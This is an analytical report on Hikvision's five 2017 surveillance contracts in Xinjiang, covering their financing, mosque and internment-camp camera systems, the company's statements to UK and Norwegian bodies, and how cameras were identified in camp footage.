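# Hikvision's contracts and role in mass surveillance and internment camps in Xinjiang

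## Hikvision and its five Xinjiang contracts of 2017

Hikvision is a Chinese state-controlled company and the world's largest maker of video surveillance equipment. In 2017 it won five contracts to build and run surveillance systems for the police in Xinjiang, the region in China's far west that is home to most Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim Turkic people. Some of the contracts covered mosques and internment camps. Hikvision held all five until December 2024. The company's responsibility for what happened in Xinjiang depends largely on what the contracts required and how much of that work it did.

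### The campaign that created the market

The Chinese government began a "Strike Hard" campaign in Xinjiang in 2014, after a series of deadly attacks that it blamed on Uyghur separatists and religious extremists. The campaign expanded after August 2016, when Chen Quanguo, previously the Communist Party's leader in Tibet, became party leader in Xinjiang. The regional government recruited tens of thousands of police and put up checkpoints, street-corner police stations and cameras. From the spring of 2017 it also sent very large numbers of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslims, without trial, to internment camps for political indoctrination. Outside estimates of the number of detainees range from several hundred thousand to more than a million. The government has never published a figure.

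Chinese officials at first denied that the camps existed. From October 2018 they described them as vocational training centres that taught Mandarin, law and job skills to people at risk of extremism. In December 2019 the regional governor said that all the trainees had graduated. The United Nations human rights office concluded in August 2022 that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity, a finding the Chinese government rejects.

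Adrian Zenz, a German anthropologist who studies Chinese budgets and procurement notices, calculated that Xinjiang's spending on domestic security rose by about 93 percent in 2017, to RMB 57.95 billion (some $8.6 billion at that year's average exchange rate). His research also documents the police recruitment and the building of the camps. The increase in spending explains why a camera company would want to be in Xinjiang in 2017, but the figures are totals under budget headings and don't show which companies received the money. Zenz later led the release of the Xinjiang Police Files, a large leak of internal police documents. His quoted comments in Axios' *Hikvision cameras help Xinjiang police ensnare Uyghurs* (2022) concern the density of surveillance, not the company.

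### Who controls Hikvision

Hikvision grew out of the No. 52 Research Institute of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defence contractor, in 2001. Its shares have traded in Shenzhen since May 2010. The *Surveillance Tech Series* by the Uyghur Human Rights Project (UHRP), an advocacy group in Washington, reports that five state-owned bodies together hold more than 40 percent of the shares. That is short of a majority, but Hikvision's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) names CETC as the company's "actual controller", the term in Chinese company law for whoever has the final say over a firm, and CETC's subsidiary CETHIK as its controlling shareholder.

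The Intercept's *Leaked Tape Reveals How Spy Camera Firm Used Ex-U.S. Official* (2023) notes that Hikvision calls itself independent. The analyst Conor Healy calls it "functionally an extension of the state" and points out that its chairman, Chen Zongnian, was also director of the No. 52 Institute. The ownership record supports a position between these two. CETC can choose and overrule the people who run Hikvision, which matters because CETC also built the police data system that flags Xinjiang residents for detention. But this control is not evidence that CETC was involved in the five contracts.

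### Where the evidence comes from

Most of what outsiders know about the contracts comes from documents that the Chinese authorities or Hikvision published. Several of the original web pages now survive only as archived copies. A tender is the government's specification of what a winning bidder must supply, so it is good evidence of what the police wanted and ordered but poor evidence of what anyone installed. Hikvision's annual reports are good evidence of its debts, which a listed company has every reason to report accurately, but the company has little reason to tell shareholders what its cameras are used to monitor.

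The organisation that did most to find and join up these papers is IPVM, a US trade publication on video surveillance. Its main text on the subject is a white paper of May 2022 by Healy, in *Hikvision, Xinjiang, Uyghurs & Human Rights Abuses*. IPVM takes no advertising or sponsorship and lives mainly on fees from more than 15,000 subscribers. Hikvision has been at odds with it for years. A Hikvision executive accused it in 2017 of tabloid-style lies, the company left the US industry association in 2021 rather than share membership with it, and it complained to Congress that IPVM was lobbying without registering. (IPVM reviewed its contacts with officials and decided that it had no duty to register.)

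None of this affects the documents, which anyone who reads Chinese can check. It is fair to say, though, that Healy wrote the paper quickly and as a case against Hikvision, while the US government was considering much harsher sanctions. The published text still contains a bracketed reminder to "find and insert that other quote". His quotations from tenders deserve more trust than his summaries and calculations.

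Much of the press coverage also originates with IPVM, so there are fewer independent sources than outlets. The Intercept, for example, got its leaked recording from IPVM, although it also quotes a contract it obtained itself.

Beijing attacks Zenz more fiercely than any other researcher in this field. It sanctioned him in March 2021 and dismisses his findings as fabrications. Its supporters point to his employer, the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation, an American anti-communist organisation. Readers who distrust him can disregard his work and lose some of the background but very little about Hikvision's contracts, because the tenders and the company's accounts don't depend on his research.

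### Four degrees of involvement

The statement that Hikvision is in Xinjiang can mean several things. At a minimum, the company makes a camera that a distributor resells, and it may never learn where the camera went. If it sells directly to the police, it at least knows its customer. If it also designs and installs the system, its engineers have to know which buildings the cameras will cover. It may then run the system for years, with staff or contractors who maintain it and can see that it is still in use.

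In 2021 Hikvision gave its usual defence to Fraser Sampson, then the UK's biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, telling him that "we do not oversee and control our devices" once installers have them. Sampson replied that in the Xinjiang projects, operational matters were "expressly within the company's contractual remit". Judging by the wording of the contracts, he was right. The defence is reasonable for a camera sold by a shop in Manchester, and it may hold for a good deal of Hikvision equipment in Xinjiang, but it does not work for a system that the company signed up to build and operate.

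Xinjiang probably has a considerable amount of Hikvision equipment beyond what the five contracts cover. Healy cites a tender from the Aksu area in which officials justified buying from Hikvision without competition by saying that most county and city "stability maintenance" command centres already used its platform. The officials had an interest in making the purchase look inevitable, and their remark does not establish who sold and installed those platforms. The five contracts are therefore only the part of Hikvision's business in the region for which its own obligations are documented.

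### How a public-private partnership works

All five contracts were public-private partnerships (PPPs), in which a company finances and builds a public project, then runs it for years, while the government repays the company over time. In an ordinary sale, the relationship can end once the supplier has delivered and the police have paid. IPVM gives the full form used in Xinjiang as "design-build-finance-operate-transfer".

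The contract for Pishan, a county in southern Xinjiang, shows the sequence:

1. The authorities publish a tender for a countywide "security protection and prevention control system", and Hikvision wins it.
2. A local subsidiary, Pishan Haishi Yongan Electronic Technology, takes on the project.
3. The Hikvision group borrows from a bank. As security it pledges "all the rights and benefits" of the PPP agreement, which in practice chiefly means the government's future payments. At the end of 2021 it still owed RMB 215.78 million on this loan, at interest rates of about 4.3 to 4.4 percent.
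4. The company builds the system and then operates and maintains it, while government payments cover the cost and a return.
5. When the term runs out, the system passes to the government.

The arrangement gave Hikvision a lasting interest in the Pishan project. The company could not collect its money in 2018 and leave, because its loan depended on an agreement that had many years to run.

The meaning of "operate" is less clear than critics tend to assume. It could mean watching the screens, or replacing broken cameras and keeping the servers running. Pierre-Richard Prosper, an American lawyer whom Hikvision hired to review the five projects, told a conference in 2023 that government officials worked in the command centres and were responsible for passing information on. Hikvision had an obvious interest in that account, but it is also how one would expect a police system to work. The safer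 reading is that Hikvision undertook to keep the systems running and the police decided what to do with the results. Even on that reading, Hikvision's role counts as operation and is a much closer connection than selling cameras.

### The five contracts

In the recording that The Intercept published, Prosper says Hikvision bid for about 15 projects in Xinjiang and won five. One is in Urumqi, the regional capital. The others are in four southern counties where Uyghurs are the large majority: Moyu, Pishan, Yutian and Luopu (Karakax, Guma, Keriya and Lop in Uyghur).

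The values, scope and operating dates below come from Healy, the loans from Hikvision's *2021 Annual Report*, and the subsidiaries' names from Biometric Update's *Hikvision cancels 5 biometric surveillance contracts in Xinjiang*.

| Place | Value | Scope | Hikvision to operate until | Loan outstanding at end of 2021, and date due | Local subsidiary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urumqi (High-tech Zone) | $73 million | About 30,000 cameras, video analysis hub, data centres, police checkpoints, drones | 2028 | RMB 245.5 million, June 2028 | Urumqi Haishi Xinan Electronic Technology |
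| Yutian | $58 million | "Safe city" policing system, mosques | 2034 | RMB 95.6 million, March 2034 | Yutian Haishi Meitian Electronic Technology |
| Luopu | $55 million | Countywide surveillance system, video monitoring and analysis centre | No date given | RMB 221.6 million, March 2035 | Luopu Haishi Dingxin Electronic Technology |
| Pishan | $53 million | Countywide facial recognition, mosques, an internment camp | 2040 | RMB 215.8 million, March 2040 | Pishan Haishi Yongan Electronic Technology |
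| Moyu | $46 million | About 35,000 cameras, mosques, an internment camp | 2035 | RMB 176.8 million, March 2035 | Moyu Haishi Electronic Technology |

(Elsewhere in the same paper Healy adds a camp to the Yutian project, though his own list of its contents has none.)

The annual report confirms that Hikvision, through its group, was a party to all five PPP agreements and had borrowed against each one. The five loans still came to about RMB 955 million at the end of 2021. The loan notes do not confirm the value of the contracts, which comes from IPVM. IPVM's five dollar figures add up to $285 million, but it gives a total of about $275 million, or RMB 1.86 billion. Someone probably converted the individual values and the total on different days, since RMB 1.86 billion comes to $275 million at the mid-2017 exchange rate and about $285 million at the rate at the end of that year. The renminbi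 total is the better number to use.

The end dates are a little less certain. For the four projects where IPVM gives an operating date, it matches the year the bank loan falls due. Either the bank lent for the full life of each contract, which would be normal, or IPVM took its dates from the loan notes. The Council on Ethics of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which recommended selling the fund's Hikvision shares, put the operating periods at 11 to 21 years. Eleven years from 2017 gives 2028, as in Urumqi, but 21 years gives 2038, two years before the Pishan loan falls due. The dates agree if the Pishan period began when the system went live, in about 2019. Either way, Hikvision committed itself for more than a decade. Judging by the other four projects, the Luopu contract probably ran to 2035.

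The documented figure for Hikvision alone is a little over a quarter of the $1 billion in Xinjiang business that some accounts attribute to it. The larger figure comes from 2018 reporting by Charles Rollet, then of IPVM, who found that Hikvision and its Chinese rival Dahua had together won more than $1 billion in surveillance projects there, but later accounts left out Dahua.

The contracts' total of RMB 1.86 billion (about $275 million), spread over a decade or more, is small for a company with about $12 billion in revenue in 2021. It equals about 3 percent of what Xinjiang spent on security in 2017 alone. Hikvision also used the same model outside Xinjiang. The largest of the pledged loans in the 2021 accounts, RMB 498 million, was for a police video network in Xi'an, a mostly Han Chinese city far to the east. The Xinjiang contracts differ in the campaign they served and in some of the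 places they put under surveillance.

It is harder to establish whether Hikvision's own employees did the work on the ground. IPVM found job advertisements from 2017 to 2019 for posts with Hikvision in Urumqi, including one for a senior engineer to lead the design of large "safe city" projects. Many were open only to Han Chinese, and they gave the workplace as a camp of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. Hikvision replied that it had no research institute in Xinjiang, that it had not approved the notices of one recruitment firm, and that its Urumqi posts were meant to serve commercial customers, not government projects. The last point is hard to reconcile with the advertisement for the senior engineer, who was expected to have experience in the public security, transport or government sectors. However, the advertisements show only an intention to hire, and none links a named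 employee to any of the five projects.

### The US listing and the exit

The US Department of Commerce put Hikvision on its Entity List in 2019, which bars American firms from selling technology to a listed company without a licence. In March 2023, it added the five Xinjiang subsidiaries by name. A month later, Hikvision published its annual report for 2022, which left out the five projects even though the contracts were still in force. Hikvision had disclosed the projects in each of the previous four years, and The Intercept noticed the omission.

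On 13 December 2024 Hikvision announced in a stock exchange filing that the five subsidiaries were terminating their contracts, between three and a half and 15 years before the loans recorded in 2021 were due. Hikvision gave no reason in the filing. Biometric Update presumes that the company wanted to head off further sanctions from the incoming Trump administration. The timing fits that explanation, but it remains a guess, and Hikvision has not presented the exit as an admission of anything. The filing also does not identify who took over the systems. Ending the contracts would not in itself have removed any cameras, and tens of thousands had been ordered for Moyu and Urumqi alone. Somebody presumably maintains those that were installed, perhaps the police or another contractor.

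### Hikvision equipment in Xinjiang since then

The best recent evidence on who supplies Xinjiang's surveillance equipment is *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), a September study by the Washington research group C4ADS of government purchasing in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. It found that Hikvision remains a major manufacturer of the surveillance equipment these governments buy, despite US sanctions, and that the projects rely largely on domestic distributors, above all China's three big telecommunications companies.

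For Xinjiang, *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) draws on 112,077 procurement records from September 2020 to April 2025, plus 21,572 from the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary body that governs parts of the region. C4ADS searched for 165 Chinese terms such as "facial recognition" and flagged a contract only if it contained at least two of them, since a single term might appear in an order for school computers.

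This left 368 contracts for Xinjiang, according to *The Paper Trail of Repression* (Introvigne, 2026). Police bureaus were listed as the buyer in 55 of them. The most frequent supplier was a local firm, Xinjiang Zhixiang Technology, with 14 contracts, followed by China Mobile's Xinjiang branch with ten and CCS Public Information Industry with seven. Hikvision is not among these three. That would be expected if its cameras now arrive through other companies, because a China Mobile project that uses Hikvision cameras counts as a China Mobile contract.

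The records begin three years after Hikvision won its PPPs and end four months after it gave them up, so they cannot confirm the old contracts and contain little about what replaced them. C4ADS also warns that the authorities may never have published the most sensitive purchases. For the period they cover, the records suggest that Hikvision was a manufacturer whose goods others resold. Sanctions do little to restrict that trade, since a Chinese telecom company needs no American licence to buy a Chinese camera.

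## The Moyu contract and what Hikvision knew

Moyu is the best documented of the five projects, with sources beyond IPVM. Dooley (2018), in *Chinese firms cash in on Xinjiang's growing police state*, worked from a copy of the tender that the news agency AFP had obtained. The Intercept has a copy of a contract, and the Norwegian Council on Ethics' *Recommendation to exclude Hangzhou Hikvision Digital Technology Co Ltd from investment* (2020) draws on procurement records that are no longer online. Pierre-Richard Prosper, the lawyer who reviewed the five projects for Hikvision, read the company's files and described the Moyu contract much as Hikvision's critics do.

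### What the county ordered

Moyu is a poor, rural county of about 530,000 people. The tender was for around 35,000 cameras, roughly one for every 15 residents, to watch streets, schools, offices and mosques. It also included video systems for the county's re-education centres.

The tender required face recognition cameras at "the entrance of each of the 967 mosques in Moyu County", as quoted in *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China* (Healy, 2021), an expert report for an unofficial tribunal in London. These cameras compare each face with a file of identity photographs, so they can give the police a list of who attended and when. In his later white paper, Healy notes that going to a mosque could be enough for the authorities to mark someone as having "terrorist inclinations" and send them to a camp. The tender can't show how often that happened in Moyu, or whether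 one of these cameras was ever the cause.

The mosques were also to get video conference equipment to carry sermons from a studio run by the county's Ethnic Affairs Commission, the government body for minority affairs. Dooley reports that the aim was to keep imams to a "unified" government script. The county would thus know who came to prayers and decide what they heard. The tenders for Pishan and Yutian also include mosque cameras and video links, according to the Council on Ethics, but only Moyu's has a published count of mosques.

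It is less clear how much of this equipment Hikvision installed. The authorities were demolishing mosques in Xinjiang in the same years, so 967 is better read as the number ordered than the number fitted. But work did go ahead. In June 2018 a Hikvision representative told AFP that the Moyu programme was "continuing" and declined to say more because the project was "secret". Prosper also said the company began work after winning its contracts.

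The contract that The Intercept obtained describes the population: "Uyghurs account for about 97%, and most of them believe in Islam." It also mentions a strong religious atmosphere and a relatively complicated "enemy social situation". AFP's translation of what must be nearly the same sentence has "social resistance" where The Intercept has "enemy". The original is probably a stock police phrase that covers both hostile elements and general social conditions, so neither English wording should be given too much weight.

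On its own, the 97 percent population figure is background that any county might put at the front of a tender. But the text also presents religious feeling as a security problem, and the specification puts a face recognition camera at every mosque. Together, these are hard to read as anything but a plan to watch a religious community as such.

### How Moyu meant to pay

The contract was worth 309 million yuan (about $46 million). According to a government website that Dooley cites, "social investments" covered around 85 percent of it, which in a public-private partnership means money that the company puts up or borrows. The county offered Hikvision a return of 8 percent a year. In yuan, that comes to:

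- about 263 million financed privately (0.85 × 309 million), leaving some 46 million for the public side
- about 21 million in the first full year as the return on the private money (0.08 × 263 million), or 25 million if the 8 percent applied to the whole contract, which AFP's wording leaves open

The payment schedule is not public. If the county repaid the 263 million yuan with its 8 percent return in equal instalments over 17 years, from 2018 to 2035, each instalment would be about 29 million yuan (263 × 0.08 / (1 − 1.08⁻¹⁷)). The total would be roughly 490 million, some 227 million more than Hikvision put in, before any separate maintenance fee and its own borrowing costs.

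Hikvision still owed 176.8 million yuan on its Moyu loan at the end of 2021. If the interest rate was close to the 4.3 to 4.4 percent on the Pishan loan, and the company was earning 8 percent, its margin on the borrowed money was more than 6 million yuan a year, as long as the county kept paying.

There was some reason to worry about that. In the first ten months of 2017 Moyu spent over a billion yuan on public security, more than three times its total revenue. The Hikvision contract alone was worth nearly as much as that revenue. The county hoped to raise the money from traffic fines, which the new cameras would increase. At 200 yuan a fine, a common penalty in China, an annual instalment of 29 million yuan would take about 145,000 fines, more than one for every four residents. It seems more likely that the county was counting on help from higher levels of government. In April 2018 Xinjiang's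 government announced that it would suspend such partnerships as part of a national crackdown on debt, but the notice soon disappeared from its website.

Hikvision was in effect a lender to the county as well as its supplier, with money at stake until 2035. That doesn't show that anyone at Hikvision looked at the footage or learned what the police did with it.

### "We don't know where and how"

When Reuters asked about the Xinjiang partnerships in 2019, Hikvision answered, "We don't know where and how our products being sold or being used." Hikvision (2021) was more careful in its letter to Fraser Sampson, signed by its UK marketing director, Justin Hollis. It said that it has no access to its devices without the user's permission, and that "Operational matters are not within our remit."

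The 2019 answer cannot be right for Moyu. The tender specified where the cameras would go, so Hikvision knew it was undertaking to equip 967 mosque entrances. The 2021 version is little more plausible. IPVM reports that Moyu's operating term runs to 2035, and the Council on Ethics found the project in an official list of partnerships for the prefecture, where the contract periods cover operation and maintenance as well as construction.

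Hikvision can still make the narrower claim that it did not know what the police did with the results. This could well be true of the technicians. A technician could replace broken cameras outside a mosque for years without learning that the police had questioned a man they saw on one. Prosper went further and said that Hikvision built the systems and handed them over without knowing how the government intended to use them, but Axios' *Hikvision internal review found contracts targeted Uyghurs* notes that he offered no documents in support. An order for mosque cameras with face recognition made at least part of the intended use clear.

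Hikvision has also described the contracts in a way that doesn't match them. In February 2023 a vice president of the company, Jeffrey He, met Scotland's biometrics commissioner in Edinburgh. According to the note by the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner (2023), Hikvision said that the specification had been to build five "education facilities", with cameras as part of the construction. It disputed having known their precise future purpose and denied any continuing role in running or monitoring them. None of the five projects fits that description. Moyu's was a countywide surveillance network, and all five contracts were still in force at the time of the meeting. The note is a summary and may misstate what Hikvision said, but if it is accurate, Hikvision gave a public official a false account of its contracts.

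### The exchange with Fraser Sampson

Hollis's letter was part of a long and mostly fruitless correspondence. In July 2021 a House of Commons committee recommended a ban on Hikvision, and the company wrote to its British partners, calling the committee's claims about the internment camps unsubstantiated and inviting questions. Sampson obtained that letter and sent the company questions.

In *Letter from Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner to Hikvision*, Sampson (2021) asked whether the company accepted that crimes were taking place in Xinjiang, whether the camps used its cameras, and, if so, whether it claimed not to have known this. He added that public concern in such cases is less about deliberate intent, which is notoriously hard to prove, than about companies "looking the other way".

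Hikvision answered only the first of these, saying it was "not a competent arbiter" of whether crimes were taking place. Hollis said written replies to pointed questions tend to end in "a kangaroo trial by media", and offered a meeting with Prosper instead.

Sampson's office accepted, and he wrote to Prosper, citing the tender document for Pishan. His best-known phrase, "very clearly a joint enterprise arrangement", refers to that contract, not Moyu's. Sampson (2021), in *Letter from Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner to Ambassador Pierre-Richard Prosper*, pointed to how the document divided the risks. Hikvision bore the design, operation and maintenance risks, the government bore the legal and policy risks, and the two shared the risk of events outside anyone's control. The term was 21 years, including one year of construction. He then asked what Hikvision did in all five projects.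 Moyu is in the same prefecture and used the same type of partnership, so its terms were probably similar, but this is an inference.

Hikvision later cited commercial confidentiality. Sampson replied that he could not see how his questions involved it. In April 2022 the office of the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner (2022) complained that the company had left them unanswered for more than eight months. IPVM's *Hikvision Refuses UK Surveillance Camera Commissioner Inquiries On Human Rights Abuses* (2021) explains that the post carries no enforcement powers, so the office could not force a reply.

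Sampson repeated his questions about the camps in October 2023, a few days before he left office. *Hikvision publishes response to Surveillance Camera Commissioner Office* (Moore, 2023) summarises the company's answer, which quoted one sentence from Prosper's review and denied that Hikvision had demanded a non-disclosure agreement before it would meet Sampson. A company may have honest reasons not to discuss police contracts in China, where the subject can be legally risky, but Hikvision could have said whether it operated the systems without describing how they worked.

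### The Prosper review

The sentence Hikvision quoted is the only part of the review that it has published. Prosper prosecuted war crimes for the United Nations and was later the US ambassador-at-large for war crimes issues under George W. Bush. By 2019 he was a partner at Arent Fox, a Washington law and lobbying firm. Hikvision says his investigation began in January 2019, while IPVM says he was hired in May. Washington was already considering sanctions by then. Hikvision's representatives in Edinburgh conceded that some people would not accept the findings because the company had hired and paid him, and pointed to his reputation.

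According to the published sentence, the team did not find that Hikvision entered the five projects "with the intent to knowingly engage in human rights abuses", that the company knowingly or intentionally committed abuses "itself", or that it acted in wilful disregard.

In 2023, a recording emerged of a talk that Prosper gave to Hikvision's Australian partners near Sydney. He said his team had received at least 15,000 pages and read about 5,000 of them "line by line". Without the report, outsiders cannot judge how the team chose those pages, though reading only a third closely is not necessarily a fault, since much of a construction contract is parts lists and drawings. "The most concerning on paper was the Moyu Project," he said, because its language identified Uyghurs and called for surveillance of religious facilities. He said some of the contracts seemed to be "looking at groups and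 not isolated to a criminal". According to Axios, he recalled telling the company, "We're not going to absolve the company" and "This is a problem".

He did not withdraw his conclusion, and The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* quotes him as "very, very comfortable" with the result. He told Hikvision that he didn't think it was responsible but that there were "some flags you should have looked at". He attributed this to a "blind spot", saying that Chinese companies had heard about terrorism in Xinjiang but not about foreign complaints of abuse.

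### How both statements can be true

The recording does not prove that the published sentence was false, though critics tend to treat it as proof. The sentence is about whether Hikvision meant to take part in abuse, while the contract is evidence of what Hikvision had been told about the people and places it would be watching. A sales team in 2017 could have read that Moyu was 97 percent Uyghur, agreed to put cameras at its mosques, and sincerely regarded the work as counter-terrorism. In that case, the company would have known whom the system was for without thinking of it as abuse, and both the published finding and the criticism would stand.

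Prosper's sentence shows only that a lawyer paid by Hikvision, reading documents the company gave him, did not find evidence of bad intent. Companies seldom put such intent in writing. The word "itself" also limits the finding to Hikvision's own acts, which leaves out the main charge that it helped the police commit abuses. IPVM overreaches when it argues that the sentence "effectively admits" that abuses took place, because denying intent does not concede that the act occurred.

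The contract proves that Hikvision was on notice. The company had a document that singled out an ethnic and religious group, and any competent review before signing would have flagged it. This does not show that the people who signed in 2017 understood how large the detention campaign would become.

The blind spot is a plausible excuse for signing the contract, but it doesn't explain why Hikvision kept it until December 2024. AFP asked the company about Moyu in June 2018. By 2020, according to Axios' reading of the recording, Hikvision knew from its own lawyer that the contract language was a problem. Leaving may have been expensive and, for a state-controlled company, politically difficult, but neither would mean that Hikvision didn't know what the contract involved.

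Besides face recognition, Hikvision worked on a separate technology that classifies faces by ethnicity. It showed an "ethnic minority" detection feature at a 2018 trade event, and in November 2019 IPVM found a camera on its Chinese website advertised as telling Uyghurs from Han. Hikvision had said earlier that year that it began phasing out such functions in 2018. Healy also lists the company as a co-author of three Chinese police standards with fields for ethnicity, two of them from 2017, the year of the Moyu contract. In December 2022 a county on the southern island of Hainan awarded another firm a contract that specified a Hikvision product with Uyghur detection as standard. In *IMPORTANT* (2023), a letter to its partners, Hikvision said that it does not offer minority recognition. All this suggests that Hikvision understood that Chinese police wanted to pick out Uyghurs. But it is weak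 evidence about the equipment in Moyu, because a camera that detects Uyghurs would flag nearly everyone there.

### The Norwegian recommendation

Norway's Council on Ethics, which advises the country's sovereign wealth fund, could set aside the argument about intent because its rules don't require intent. The test is whether a company poses an "unacceptable risk" of contributing to or being responsible for serious or systematic human rights abuse. The council looks for a connection between the company's operations and the abuse, and the company must have either actively contributed to the abuse or known about it and not tried to prevent it. The abuse must also be continuing or likely to recur.

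On 14 January 2020 the Council on Ethics concluded that Hikvision met this test and recommended excluding it. The fund had held 0.32 percent of the company at the end of 2018, worth about 954 million Norwegian kroner (some $110 million). The council relied on the mosque and camp systems, and gave weight to the long operating terms because they made future contribution likely. Its reasoning is thinnest on what Hikvision knew. It "rests on the understanding" that the company knew the purpose of the technology, without arguing the point at length. The Moyu tender made a longer argument largely unnecessary, at least for the mosques.

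Hikvision gave no specific answers to a list of questions in September 2019, but it reported that its American lawyer had found no intent to break the law. It also said that the investigation had identified several deficiencies in its compliance system and corporate structure, a finding that the published sentence leaves out. After seeing a draft of the recommendation in November, the company replied that US sanctions were politically motivated, that it was a misunderstanding to think it knew what went on in the camps, and that the council relied too much on "outside news and media". It did not say what it was doing to avoid contributing to abuses.

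In September 2020 Norges Bank, which manages the fund, told the Council on Ethics that it would not process the case because it no longer held the shares. The council withdrew its recommendation four days later, so Norway never formally excluded Hikvision and the bank never ruled on the evidence. The council says Hikvision has since told it that the company is no longer involved in the five contracts. The council also says it will not assess Hikvision again.

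Hikvision's *2024 ESG Report*, published in April 2025, covers the year in which the company gave up the contracts. Its human rights section describes a global policy, new guidelines for finding and correcting human rights risks, and attendance at a United Nations forum in Geneva, but does not mention Xinjiang.

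## Hikvision cameras in the internment camps

Two of the five contracts, those for Moyu and Pishan, included surveillance equipment for internment camps. Film footage and a former detainee's account also indicate that Hikvision cameras were present at detention sites, but neither source links a particular camera to either contract.

### Camp systems in the contracts

The evidence is clearest for Pishan, where IPVM found that the tender required cameras in a "Transformation Through Education Center". Jamestown Foundation's *Table 1*, a list of government tenders for re-education facilities that appears to be Zenz's work, has an entry for Pishan that must be the same project. The entry, dated 22 August 2017, is for a camp surveillance system bought through a public-private partnership worth 336 million yuan. The list doesn't include suppliers, but the county, contract type and price (about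 $50 million, against IPVM's $53 million) all fit Hikvision's project. The camp's Chinese name places it under the county's justice bureau, so a bidder could hardly have mistaken it for an ordinary school.

People who have read the Moyu documents describe them differently. Dooley reports six "video monitoring systems" for the county's re-education centres. IPVM reports six panoramic cameras for a single camp, and The Intercept also mentions panoramic cameras. Translation may explain the difference, because Chinese tenders often count equipment with a word that means "set". Six sets of panoramic monitoring equipment could become six systems in one English version and six cameras in another.

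Six cameras would be very few for Moyu's camp. The tender covered around 35,000 cameras in all, and in the summer of 2017 Moyu was building a re-education complex with two five-storey buildings, which it later expanded to eight. In January 2018 Ruoqiang, a county further east, ordered 122 cameras to cover the whole of one facility with "no dead angles". Six panoramic cameras, which each see in many directions from one mounting, could have watched the yards and walls of Moyu's camp but not its cells. If IPVM's wording is right, any cameras in the cells came from another purchase.

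Healy's claim that the Yutian project included a camp is unconvincing because it contradicts his own list of the project's contents. IPVM's earlier article found camps in two of the tenders and cited a third only for mosques. According to the Jamestown Foundation list, Yutian did buy monitoring equipment for its camp through two small tenders in March and July 2017, worth 2.37 million and 0.49 million yuan. Luopu and Pishan also made small purchases of camp security equipment early that year. Hikvision may have made some of this equipment, but the list does not show whether it did, and none of the purchases were part of Hikvision's partnership contracts.

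AFP, IPVM and The Intercept cite no delivery note, acceptance certificate or maintenance record for the camp equipment. Such records may well exist, since a county would normally inspect a system before starting to pay for it. Hikvision's and Prosper's remarks that work went ahead concern the projects as a whole, and a contractor could drop six cameras from an order of 35,000 without outsiders knowing. UHRP writes that Hikvision's networks are installed "in and around internment camps", but it relies on AFP and IPVM for this, so it is not an independent source.

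In mid-2018 the Chinese government still denied that the camps existed, although local authorities had been seeking bids for camp equipment on public websites for two years. Hikvision told Norway's Council on Ethics that it did not know what went on in the camps, but did not say whether it had agreed to put cameras there. It came closest to answering in Edinburgh in 2023, when it told Scotland's biometrics commissioner that the contracts had been for "education facilities" with cameras. If the company meant the camps, it was admitting that it had agreed to equip them. But the description fits the five projects so badly that it is risky to draw conclusions from it.

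### Cameras on film

In 2019 the BBC filmed a re-education camp, and IPVM identified one of the cameras in the footage as a Hikvision DarkfighterX. Healy doesn't say where the camp was, and IPVM treats it as separate from the five contracts.

The other images come from Guan Heng, a Chinese traveller who drove through Xinjiang with coordinates from a BuzzFeed News map of suspected camps. He filmed from a safe distance with a rented telephoto camcorder. Lu (2025) interviewed Guan for *Man who filmed Uyghur concentration camps now fights for his own freedom* and reports that he filmed in October 2020 and released the video a year later, after leaving China. Healy mistakenly dates the visit to November 2021. By October 2020, officials had been saying for ten months that all the camps' "trainees" had graduated.

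An analyst identifies a camera from a picture by comparing the shape of its housing, the position of its lenses and its mounting with the manufacturer's product photographs. The DarkfighterX is a pan-tilt-zoom camera, which an operator can turn and zoom remotely. The PanoVu, which IPVM also recognised, combines several lenses in one large body. Both are bulky and fairly distinctive, so a sharp image can be enough to name the product line, though probably not the exact model. A bullet camera is much harder to identify because it is a short tube, usually with a hood over the lens, and most manufacturers sell something similar. Hikvision has also made cameras for other companies to sell under their own brands.

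Radio Free Asia's *Video from Xinjiang provides fresh evidence of China’s Uyghur repression* reports that Guan filmed two sites in Mori county. It describes the first, which had watchtowers and surveillance cameras, as a detention centre, and gives the second its official name, Mori County Detention Center. Healy refers to a single "Mori camp". The table lists what IPVM identified there and elsewhere.

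| Place | Type of site | Cameras | Strength of identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC footage, 2019 | Re-education camp | One DarkfighterX | Product line named |
| Mori | Camp (Healy) or detention centre (Radio Free Asia) | Four DarkfighterX, one PanoVu | Product lines named |
| Saybagh district, Urumqi | Prison | One PanoVu | Product line named |
| Yanqi | Detention centre | One Darkfighter | Product line named |
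| Jimsar | Detention centre | One bullet camera | "Typical Hikvision casing" only |

A Chinese detention centre normally holds people under criminal investigation, and a prison holds people a court has sentenced, whereas the camps held people outside the criminal process. Three of Guan's four places are therefore not camps by Healy's labels, and the fourth is doubtful. In practice the line was less clear. Shufu county, for example, planned a re-education school directly behind its new detention centre. BuzzFeed's map, which the Pulitzer Center (2020) also published, covers sites with "the hallmarks of prisons and internment camps" without always separating the two. Guan could not tell prisons and camps apart by their watchtowers and barbed wire.

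Nathan Ruser, a researcher at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, counted 18 detention facilities in the video. Alison Killing, an architect who worked on BuzzFeed's map, said the video confirmed what her team believed was happening in Xinjiang, DW reports. Both were assessing the buildings, so their comments don't support IPVM's conclusions about the cameras.

Identifying a camera as Hikvision's, even with certainty, establishes only who made it. Hikvision sells much of its equipment through distributors and is the largest manufacturer in its home market, so its cameras are probably on many Chinese prisons that the company never dealt with. The five contracts cover none of Guan's four places. Saybagh is in Urumqi, but Hikvision's Urumqi contract was for a different district, the High-tech Zone. The footage also can't show whether a camera worked or who watched its pictures.

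Most of the cameras that IPVM recognised in the video were Hikvision's, and a few were from its rival Dahua, according to Techdirt's *An Unplanned, Ad-Hoc Collaboration*. This covers only recognisable cameras, and large, unusual models are the easiest to recognise, so it can't be used to estimate Hikvision's share of all the cameras at these sites, especially those inside.

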